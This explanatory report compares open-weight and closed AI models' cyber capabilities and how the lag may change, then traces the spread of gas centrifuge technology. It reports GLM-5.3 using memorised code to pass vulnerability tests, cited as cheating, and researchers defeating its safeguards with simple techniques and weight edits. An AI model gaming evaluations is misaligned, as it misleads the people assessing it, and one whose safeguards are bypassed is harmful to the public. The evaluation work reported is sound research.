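GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader tests. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

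Irregular also found a problem that could affect many such tests. When it planted flaws in well-known open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on memorised code in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what the testers changed. That would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original, so scores on such tests may overstate how well it would do against real software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter.

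GLM-5.3 appears to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an exploit, but probably not at long attacks or at cybersecurity as a whole. Anthropic's withholding kept exploit-writing capability scarce for a little under five months.

Other open-weight models have fallen further short or are harder to judge. UK AISI / CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly below the best closed models. It never reached the most serious kind of exploit on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The closed models' rate is much higher than Mythos Preview's in Anthropic's test, so either the best closed models had improved a lot by July or the two set-ups are too different to compare.

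In November the Israeli company A Security tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 against five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It used web applications built for the test, so no model could have memorised them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek's model found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run, which matched or beat all the closed models. But A Security gave each model the same list of 100 leads, which is easier than searching from nothing, and it included no model from Anthropic. None of these tests shows that an open-weight model equals the best closed models of late 2026.

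### The measured lag in cybersecurity

The most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they came out, and looked for the closed models that performed about as well.

One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as analysing a program without its source code. Someone with a general technical background could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest take ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

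The other kind of test used a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack alone. The main one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier. The headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far DeepSeek's model lagged.

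AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck for lack of persistence rather than hacking skill. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune them for the tests as a determined attacker might.

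By late July, Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap with the best closed models. On the same network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best in seven of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks without help once someone had given it access.

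Two other studies give similar lags. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete half the time. The best closed models it covers managed tasks of just over three hours, and it puts Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind. The length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long. But the result depends on how much computing the testers allow. When they reran one closed model's failures with a larger allowance, its figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

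Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into a single index. On this index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six to seven months before August is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This estimate fits Irregular's results better than Anthropic's, probably because the index covers more than exploit writing.

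| Study | Open-weight model | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network | nearly 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | simulated network | more than 7 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | tasks timed by human experts | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

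These figures are close to the four to six months for general capability, or slightly longer. A leader hoping to withhold hacking ability would need it to spread much more slowly than harmless abilities, and there is no sign that it does. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

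### Biology

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities. Taken at face value, open-weight models' near-equal scores on written tests would imply hardly any lag, but the same models fell far short of human experts in 2025 when OpenAI tested them on practical problems such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

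A lag in practical skill is much harder to measure. AISI can run a simulated cyberattack ten times, repeat the test on the next model and compare the results. A realistic biology test needs volunteers, a laboratory and a harmless substitute for the dangerous work, and it may take weeks. By the time the results are in, developers have released newer models. Estimating a lag would also require repeating the experiment with several closed models of different ages. Until somebody does this, a government has no good reason to assume that the four-to-seven-month lag AISI found for hacking also applies to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

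A delay of the same length would also help defenders less if they needed vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that these take far longer to prepare than the software repairs after Mythos, for which a few weeks may have been enough.

### Restricting the use instead of the model

Anthropic relied on separation by time in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. In June it sold Fable 5, a model of the same class, using separation by safeguard, which let customers use the model for programming, research and most other work while the company blocked dangerous requests.

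Such limits are much harder to enforce on a model that people can download. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Even so, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and a model that resists simple techniques might not resist a skilled and patient attacker. The researchers also modified GLM-5.3's weights, which weakened its refusals but preserved most of its normal performance.

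A safeguarded service can outlast the lag because the developer can keep replacing the model behind it. But the safeguard only prevents misuse of abilities that people can't get elsewhere. In the earlier example, with D, the danger level, fixed at 160, the best closed model is at 170 by month 8 and the best open-weight model is at 165. No model is then both safe to hand over and better than the free ones. A guarded service at 170 is still worth having, and its refusals still prevent misuse of the abilities between 165 and 170. But if it refuses to help someone with an attack at level 163, that person can download a model that will help.

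The refusals below 165 may still stop attackers who don't know about the open-weight model or can't run it. But the refusals also affect honest users, who may need the same help to protect a network. Z.ai gave this as a reason for releasing GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls that overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

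Vetting users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, reduces the burden on honest users without opening the capability to everyone. It works well for a large software company with a known security team, but less well for a small organisation, or for a foreign government the developer has no reason to trust. Those may be the users most tempted by a free model available without vetting.

Access through a service can also end for reasons unrelated to the user's conduct. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say the government was reacting to a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Meanwhile,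 anyone who had downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 could keep using it.

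## Whether the gap will close, hold or widen

In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months, both in hacking and in general ability. A bargain between states would have to last for years, so a leader needs some idea of how long the lag will be in future years. There are serious arguments for the gap closing, for it staying about the same and for it widening. Some concern the difference in quality and others the lag in time.

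### Diminishing returns and cheap models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the best. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, better methods make computing go 2.8 times further each year, and cheaper chips mean a dollar buys 1.4 times as much of it. The meek developer's effective computing therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

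The paper measures quality by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The removable part shrinks as effective computing grows, and after t years the leader's advantage is

A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α).

C₀ is the computing that $1,000 buys at the start, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. With α this small, a developer needs almost 90 times as much computing to halve the removable loss. Both developers start with a removable loss of 0.85. The leader's advantage peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader spends $336 million on a run, but its advantage has fallen to 0.09 because it has already removed nearly all the loss it could.

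The lag grows even as the difference in quality shrinks. By the same formula, the meek developer needs 5.8 years to reach the level the leader reached in three, and about 19 years to reach the level the leader reached in ten. For a government trying to withhold a fixed capability, this is nearly the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Real open-weight developers spend far more than $1,000 and keep raising their budgets, which is one reason they trail by months rather than years.

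The evidence that quality is converging is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had moved much closer to the best ones on a broad knowledge test. When they compared models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers newer evidence of convergence, finding that the number of developers within 100 points of the leader in Chatbot Arena's ratings has grown 2.4-fold. But people who vote there after asking everyday questions may not notice the difference between a good model and a better one.

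Gundlach and colleagues also assume that every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text, so the leader eventually runs out of things to learn. But reinforcement learning can give a model skills that the text doesn't contain, and most of the recent progress in reasoning and hacking has involved it. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their conclusion still holds for models trained this way.

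Even with a fixed target, whether the gap closes depends on what people value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, an extremely slow rate.

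The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose a job consists of separate steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps, while one that gets 98 per cent right has an even chance with 34. If both cut their error rates to a tenth, they get 99.9 and 99.8 per cent of steps right, and the gap between them on a single step shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1. But they now have an even chance of finishing jobs of 693 and 346 steps, so the gap in job length has grown from 35 steps to 347.

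Some dangerous abilities have a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, beyond which a better model adds less danger. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers with modest budgets to reach such thresholds eventually. They doubt that every danger has one, since attackers may keep benefiting from hitting more targets or attacking faster. They also show that a gap that closes usually widens first, possibly for a long time.

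### When everyone improves together

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect and a performance effect, through which the same improvements help both follower and leader. These effects suggest a different outcome. In an invented example, a leader spends $1 billion on each training run and a follower spends $100 million. Each tenfold increase in effective computing adds 10 points, and the amount of effective computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 20 months, or about fourfold each year.

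| Month | Leader | Follower | Cost of reaching 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | $1 billion |
| 20 | 110 | 100 | $100 million |
| 40 | 120 | 110 | $10 million |

By month 20 the follower has the capability that only the leader had at the start, and by month 40 a company with $10 million can have it too. The leader is still 10 points, or 20 months, ahead of the follower. If the danger level is 110, the leader can withhold that level of capability only from month 20 to month 40, even though it never loses its lead.

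If both developers also multiply their spending by ten every 20 months, each gains 20 points in that time, so the gap stays at 10 points but the lag halves to 10 months. If only the leader spends more, the gap grows, and the follower reaches 120 points 40 months after the leader does. If nothing above 110 points is useful, the leader stops gaining at month 20 and the follower catches up at month 40. Pilz and colleagues cite handwritten digit recognition as an example of such a ceiling, since programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. They add that in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a tiny remaining lead can be worth a lot.

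The record so far fits a steady gap better than a closing or widening one. The average lag Epoch AI measured grew by only a month between its two studies, although the models improved a great deal, and no measure shows open-weight models permanently catching up or falling years behind.

But the example leaves out much of what happens in practice. Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets and equal improvements for everyone, then explain how each assumption fails. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. If the estimates are roughly right (Epoch AI labels the one for GPT-5 speculative), a fourfold yearly improvement can't explain how Moonshot nearly caught up so quickly. Either Moonshot had other help, perhaps from distillation,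 or OpenAI used its computing less efficiently. The lag may therefore have held steady because several large forces happened to balance, and any of them could change.

### Computing power and chip controls

The leaders' spending on computing is one reason to expect the gap to widen. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs. Over the period it studies, the computing used to train frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field made computing only 7.5 times more efficient. A developer that can't keep buying more chips would therefore struggle to stay near the frontier. But the same paper finds that the computing needed to reach more modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, so the leaders can pull further ahead even as those capabilities spread quickly.

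Whether the gap closes also depends on who has the chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, measures concentration on a standard index where 10,000 means a monopoly. The production of frontier models scored only about 490 by developer in 2025, but the score by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all production now happens in the United States and China. The two countries released similar numbers of frontier models in 2025. Other countries may fall further behind both unless one of the two keeps publishing model weights.

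American export controls are meant to limit China's share of computing power. The largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 25 times higher. A shortage of chips could hurt more than this ratio suggests because, as Sanderson, Foley and colleagues explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some improvements in method help only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improved performance as much as using 20 to 50 times more computing power would have, but older designs can beat it at small scale. A follower with few chips might not discover that such an idea works.

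Other improvements help at any scale. In the paper's experiments on small models, combining them helped as much as having up to 3.5 times the computing. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can slow a follower but can't stop it. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that a restricted country eventually catches up on any ability with a ceiling, as long as its methods and chips keep improving at all. In the invented example, losing nine-tenths of its computing would set the follower back 10 points, or 20 months. That delay would be useful to someone building defences, but it would happen only once. It would keep growing only if the leader's computing also grew faster than the follower's.

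DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem is the chip bans, not money. The bans therefore do seem to have an effect, although the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored the American model Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) within seven months of Grok 4's release.

### Limits on publishing weights

If a follower matches the leader but keeps its weights private, O, the best open-weight capability, does not rise. This may be the quickest way for the gap to widen, and whether it happens now depends more on Chinese policy than on any laboratory discovery.

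In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against heeding only the call for open source, and judged in August that Beijing hadn't settled the balance between the two. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require licences to export the weights and private technology of certain models. According to ChinaTalk, the draft would cover any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on a mainstream evaluation.

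No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test, but four exceed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague enough to cover almost any leading model, because it counts rankings for speciality skills, usage and training efficiency as well as overall performance. Technology that is already public is exempt. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish before the rules take effect, so the draft could shorten the lag at first and lengthen it later.

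It is less clear how the rules would treat a company that posts its weights online. While the draft is pending, exporters have to register affected technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that access through apps and other services would stay outside the restrictions. If the final rules keep that exemption, foreigners could still use the best Chinese models but might lose the right to download them. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can cut off the supply, rather than a decision to do so.

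Companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot still published its model's weights on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared.

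If other developers copy Tencent and Moonshot in reducing their models' hacking ability, the lag in hacking could grow while the lag in translation or medicine stays the same. That would suit a leader who wants to share benefits without dangers, because free models would supply many of the benefits and fewer of the dangers. It would also leave the leader with less to offer. However, a skilled user may be able to get around the reductions, and a single developer who declines to make them can undo the effect.

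Chinese companies have strong reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won them trust and users around the world, but has cost them some revenue. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten in Japan built its largest model on DeepSeek V3 and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Qwen. Beijing gains influence from this dependence, and being able to withhold the next version would give it some more. Users would keep the weights they already had, but a full Chinese withdrawal would leave new users with American open-weight models, which are further behind.

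In the months before September, the debate in Washington was about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. A ban on using them would affect American companies much more than foreign governments or criminals, who could still download the weights. It would widen the gap only if it led Chinese developers to publish less.

### Private models and faster research

A leader can also widen the gap by keeping its best model for its own staff. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and they may not know what it can do. If the model is good at research, the leader can use it to find better training methods and keep those private too. In the invented example, suppose the leader's methods and chips together improve tenfold every 10 months while the follower's still take 20. The leader then gains points twice as fast as the follower, and the lag grows with each new level, much as it would if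 the leader alone kept raising its spending.

The possibility that AI will speed up AI research is the most dramatic case for a widening gap, and it has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has yet shown a sustained doubling of the pace of research at a leading developer. AI may write a large share of a company's code without producing discoveries at the same rate, since researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. Followers can also speed up their own work by buying access to the leaders' commercial models or downloading open-weight ones. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if its private tools are much better than the ones its rivals can get.

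Because public indexes leave out unreleased models, the measured lag could stay the same while the real one doubled.

### Whether the 2026 pauses helped followers

Leaders can also narrow the gap by slowing down. Pilz and colleagues anticipated that leading developers could do this if they put safety ahead of capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement-learning work for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

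Followers may have gained a few weeks, but two releases are too few to tell, and Epoch AI's 2026 figures stop on 28 May. Raschka's release-day lag fell by about a month between Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, as one would expect if the pauses had delayed the leaders. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic had stopped only part of its training. Anonymous sources also claim that Moonshot distilled GPT-6 Astra, which may have helped it. By early December the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead again.

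A pause by the leader can also shorten the lag without spreading the capability any earlier. If the leader in the invented example stops for two months before reaching 110 points, it gets there in month 22 instead of month 20. The follower still arrives in month 40, so the lag falls from 20 months to 18. If the follower relies on copying the leader, it may even arrive later. Defenders lose time in which they could have used the leader's model, so the pause does most good if the leader uses it to prepare defences or make the model safer.

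### What to watch

Signs that the gap is closing would have to come from long, unfamiliar tasks, because nearly every model eventually does well on an easy test. Rising scores on public science questions would therefore prove little. The strongest signs would be cheap open-weight models completing tasks as long as those the best closed models can complete, and customers refusing to pay more for the newest model because last year's does the job.

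The gap is holding if the lag on unpublished tests stays between about four and ten months through several more generations of models and at least one large increase in the leaders' spending. A single long or short interval between releases isn't enough evidence that the gap is changing.

The gap could widen for several reasons, each with different signs. If chips were the cause, Chinese developers' private services would fall behind along with their open-weight models. If release policy were the cause, the private services would keep pace, but developers would stop releasing open-weight models or remove particular abilities from them. Alibaba's latest Qwen is an early example of this, and whether other developers have to follow depends on China's final export rules. If the leading developers were pulling ahead through private research, outside evaluators with access to unreleased models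 would probably notice first, because those models would increasingly outperform the ones on sale.

A lag close to today's seems the most reasonable planning assumption for the next year or two. The most likely surprise is that the lag grows because Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, but a leader shouldn't count on this, since a single company that keeps publishing would be enough to prevent it.

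## How gas centrifuge technology spread between states

Gas centrifuges enrich most of the world's uranium. Governments have tried to keep the technology secret since 1960, but it had already begun to spread by then. The Soviet Union had a reliable machine in 1953, and a tenth state probably had one about twenty years later. Specialists still disagree about how hard the technology is to copy.

### How a centrifuge works

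The two main isotopes in natural uranium, uranium-235 and uranium-238, behave alike in chemical reactions but differ slightly in weight. Enrichment uses that difference to raise the share of uranium-235, a little for reactor fuel and much more for bombs.

The operators of a centrifuge plant turn uranium into a gas and feed it into a rotor, a hollow tube that spins very fast. The spin presses the heavier molecules against the wall slightly harder than the lighter ones, so the gas near the wall contains slightly more uranium-238 and the gas nearer the centre slightly more uranium-235. The National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified American documents, compares this to separating cream from milk.

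A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and handles very little of it (Physics Today, 2008), so engineers link many of them in a cascade. Machines in series raise the enrichment, because each passes its enriched gas to the next, and machines in parallel increase the amount of gas the plant can process.

A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so a government can build a plant for electricity and decide about weapons later. The operators can feed the fuel back into the same machines or rearrange the connections between them. If the plant is large enough, either method could produce enough material for a weapon before other governments could respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* estimates that a plant sized to supply one power station could produce enough for about twenty bombs a year.

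### From Virginia to the Soviet Union and back

In 1919, two British scientists suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first did this in 1934, with chlorine, and he separated uranium isotopes in 1941. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, considered his machines but stopped the work because they kept breaking down.

The wartime enrichment effort relied not on centrifuges but on methods such as gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. It used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, while a later centrifuge plant would fit in a school cafeteria, according to a comparison quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Krass writes in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that enrichment seemed unlikely to spread nuclear weapons very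 far while diffusion was the only practical method.

The comparison comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the State Department. His *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) describes how the United States gave up its early lead in centrifuges and later learned that the Soviet Union had made important progress.

The Soviet Union had put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on the centrifuge. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, was moved from a detention camp to a research institute on the Black Sea in the summer of 1946. A prisoner who returned to the West told American intelligence that one of the Germans there didn't expect the method ever to work on an industrial scale. But the team, which had started from an unsuccessful American design, perfected a simple and reliable machine in 1953. The first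 Soviet centrifuge plant opened in 1957. American intelligence did not learn about the Soviet plants until after the Soviet Union collapsed 34 years later.

The design spread much sooner because the Soviet Union let the scientists go home in 1956. Kemp describes what followed in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, edited by Sokolski. In 1957 American intelligence interviewed one of the former prisoners, West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch engineers learned the basic ideas from one of them during a long conversation at a conference. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then brought Zippe to the University of Virginia, where he reproduced the Soviet machine between 1958 and 1960.

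The American government published Zippe's reports. The AEC regarded its own centrifuge research as secret, but it doubted that the Soviet design had much potential and found it inconvenient to classify the work of a foreigner. Its officials soon changed their minds about the design, but by then they could not withdraw the reports.

### Secrecy and the civilian market

The United States had already tried to withhold centrifuges once. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three from a company in occupied West Germany. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) uses declassified records to show that the State Department opposed the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests". The machines were so weak that they would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb. Brazil had nevertheless bought some centrifuges by 1960, according to the National Security Archive.

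In February 1960 Union Carbide, an American company working for the AEC, reported that a state could build a small secret centrifuge plant without too much difficulty. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, and the secretary of state, Christian Herter, then asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their latest research. McCone admitted that controlling the technology might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying". The West Germans feared that secrecy would make their civilian work look like a weapons programme. British experts later pointed out that the published research was already enough to build inefficient machines that could produce bomb material.

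The four governments reached an informal agreement in 1960 and 1961, which Burr finds has remained in force ever since. The press found out during the negotiations, and a front-page New York Times story in October 1960 helped make the centrifuge's potential known around the world. Secrecy was strict within the United States. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

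Secrecy did not stop other countries from starting their own centrifuge research. According to Kemp's chapter, Israel and France started programmes in about 1960, China in 1961, Australia in 1965, Sweden in 1971, Italy and India in 1972, Japan in 1973 and Brazil in 1979. Nearly all based their research on Zippe's published reports. The United States also gave the technology to Britain in 1960 and let Israeli students learn centrifuge physics from American experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

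Many of these governments wanted to be able to build a bomb if they ever needed one, but they also had a civilian reason. Countries with power reactors depended on the United States or the Soviet Union for enriched uranium, and by 1970 centrifuges were the cheapest way to make it. In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop the technology together. Their joint company, Urenco, followed in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared it couldn't meet demand, which made independence more attractive.

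The treaty also created a new source of leaks. The Dutch partner was in a hurry to set up a German machine and gave contractors wide access to the designs. One contractor employed the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who stole designs for Pakistan and later sold them to other countries.

### Kemp's study of twenty countries

The case that centrifuges are easy to copy rests largely on Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and the technical requirements of the basic machine, using once-secret American and British government studies. MIT News' *3 Questions*, which counts 21 programmes, adds that Kemp's research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

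Seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines that export controls do little to restrict. Fourteen developed them far enough to make weapons material without foreign help. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production, with a standard deviation of 11 months.

The teams were often small. The American and British programmes of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, most of whom had no special training in centrifuges. They worked with ordinary metalworking equipment and finished in about 15 months. When the British built their first pilot plant, they hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make the parts on an assembly line. Australia took the longest of the countries that worked without foreign help, almost six years, but its team began with three people and never exceeded six.

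Kemp concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him explaining that the technology has stayed the same while states have become more capable. Engineers today have better machine tools, computers and far more published research than the teams of the 1960s. Kemp thinks that technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should focus on why states want nuclear weapons.

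That would be a major change in policy. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins takes Kemp's argument seriously but notes that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons. He doubts that one article will settle the debate.

### Programmes that took much longer

Union Carbide estimated how long a country starting from nothing would need to build a centrifuge plant for a weapons programme. Its estimates were less optimistic, even though the company thought a secret plant was feasible.

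| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

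Union Carbide's team had built successful machines and a working cascade by 1964, yet the company's estimates for the first two groups rose by 2.5 to 3 years. It also thought that knowing about American developments would save a country two or three years, so secrecy could still delay the technology's spread somewhat.

Several real programmes took longer. Iran began work in 1985 and obtained foreign designs and parts in about 1987, but spent the years until 1997 trying to get a centrifuge to work. It did not test its first complete cascade until April 2006. Iran suspended enrichment for diplomatic reasons from late 2003 until January 2006, but even without that pause the work took more than eighteen years. Iran eventually mastered the technology. By early 2025, the advanced centrifuges it was using to enrich uranium outnumbered those of its first model, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*.

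Libya began trying to build gas centrifuges in the early 1980s but never produced a working one, despite help from a European expert. It later bought thousands of components and a precision machine shop. When inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the equipment still in its boxes.

Iraq's experience suggests that a skilled adviser can be more useful than a drawing. Physics Today reports that Iraq's covert programme began in 1987 and struggled until several German engineers helped. Iraq then tested a modified version of an old Urenco design just before the war of January 1991. Engineers often know things they have never written down, such as which small error will ruin a part or what an unusual vibration means. Someone working only from documents has to discover these things by trial and error.

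A country with good instructions may still be unable to make the parts or equipment it needs. Pakistan had Khan's stolen designs, but Burr notes that it also needed secret purchasing networks to obtain equipment abroad. Export controls can slow such purchases, and the purchases can reveal the programme to foreign intelligence. Western governments used what they learned about Pakistan's and Iran's purchases to delay both programmes, but they didn't stop either one.

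Kemp replies that Pakistan and Khan's customers made the task harder for themselves by trying to copy an advanced machine from incomplete instructions, when the simple Soviet design would probably have been quicker. He concedes that experienced engineers helped Iraq and South Africa, and that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. His list of twenty countries that "successfully acquired" centrifuges includes Libya, although according to a note in the same chapter, its programme never succeeded.

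### Which evidence separates the two views

The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Kemp's 25 months end when a machine is ready for mass production, while Union Carbide's five to nine years run until a plant is complete, so both could be right. In 1960 Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges together. But its team then built a small cascade within the 15 months it spent developing the machine, so linking centrifuges into cascades doesn't seem to explain most of the difference.

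A fair test of how much unwritten skill matters would compare countries that learned from people with countries that had only the published reports. The American team could draw on Zippe's work in Virginia, and Britain received the technology from the United States, so their 15 months are weak evidence of how long it takes to learn from the reports alone. Australia's six years may be a better guide, though the delay could equally be due to its tiny team. If the crucial skills could pass only from person to person, most countries that started from the reports should have failed. They didn't, which suggests that a lack of unwritten skill rarely does more than delay a programme.

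The evidence on export controls is weaker. Of the nine programmes from Israel's to Brazil's, only Brazil's began after suppliers tightened their rules in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The others succeeded when equipment was easier to buy. Kemp's claim that today's controls would not have stopped them rests on his analysis of what the simple machine requires. That analysis is plausible, but it has had little testing because few countries have started from nothing under modern controls.

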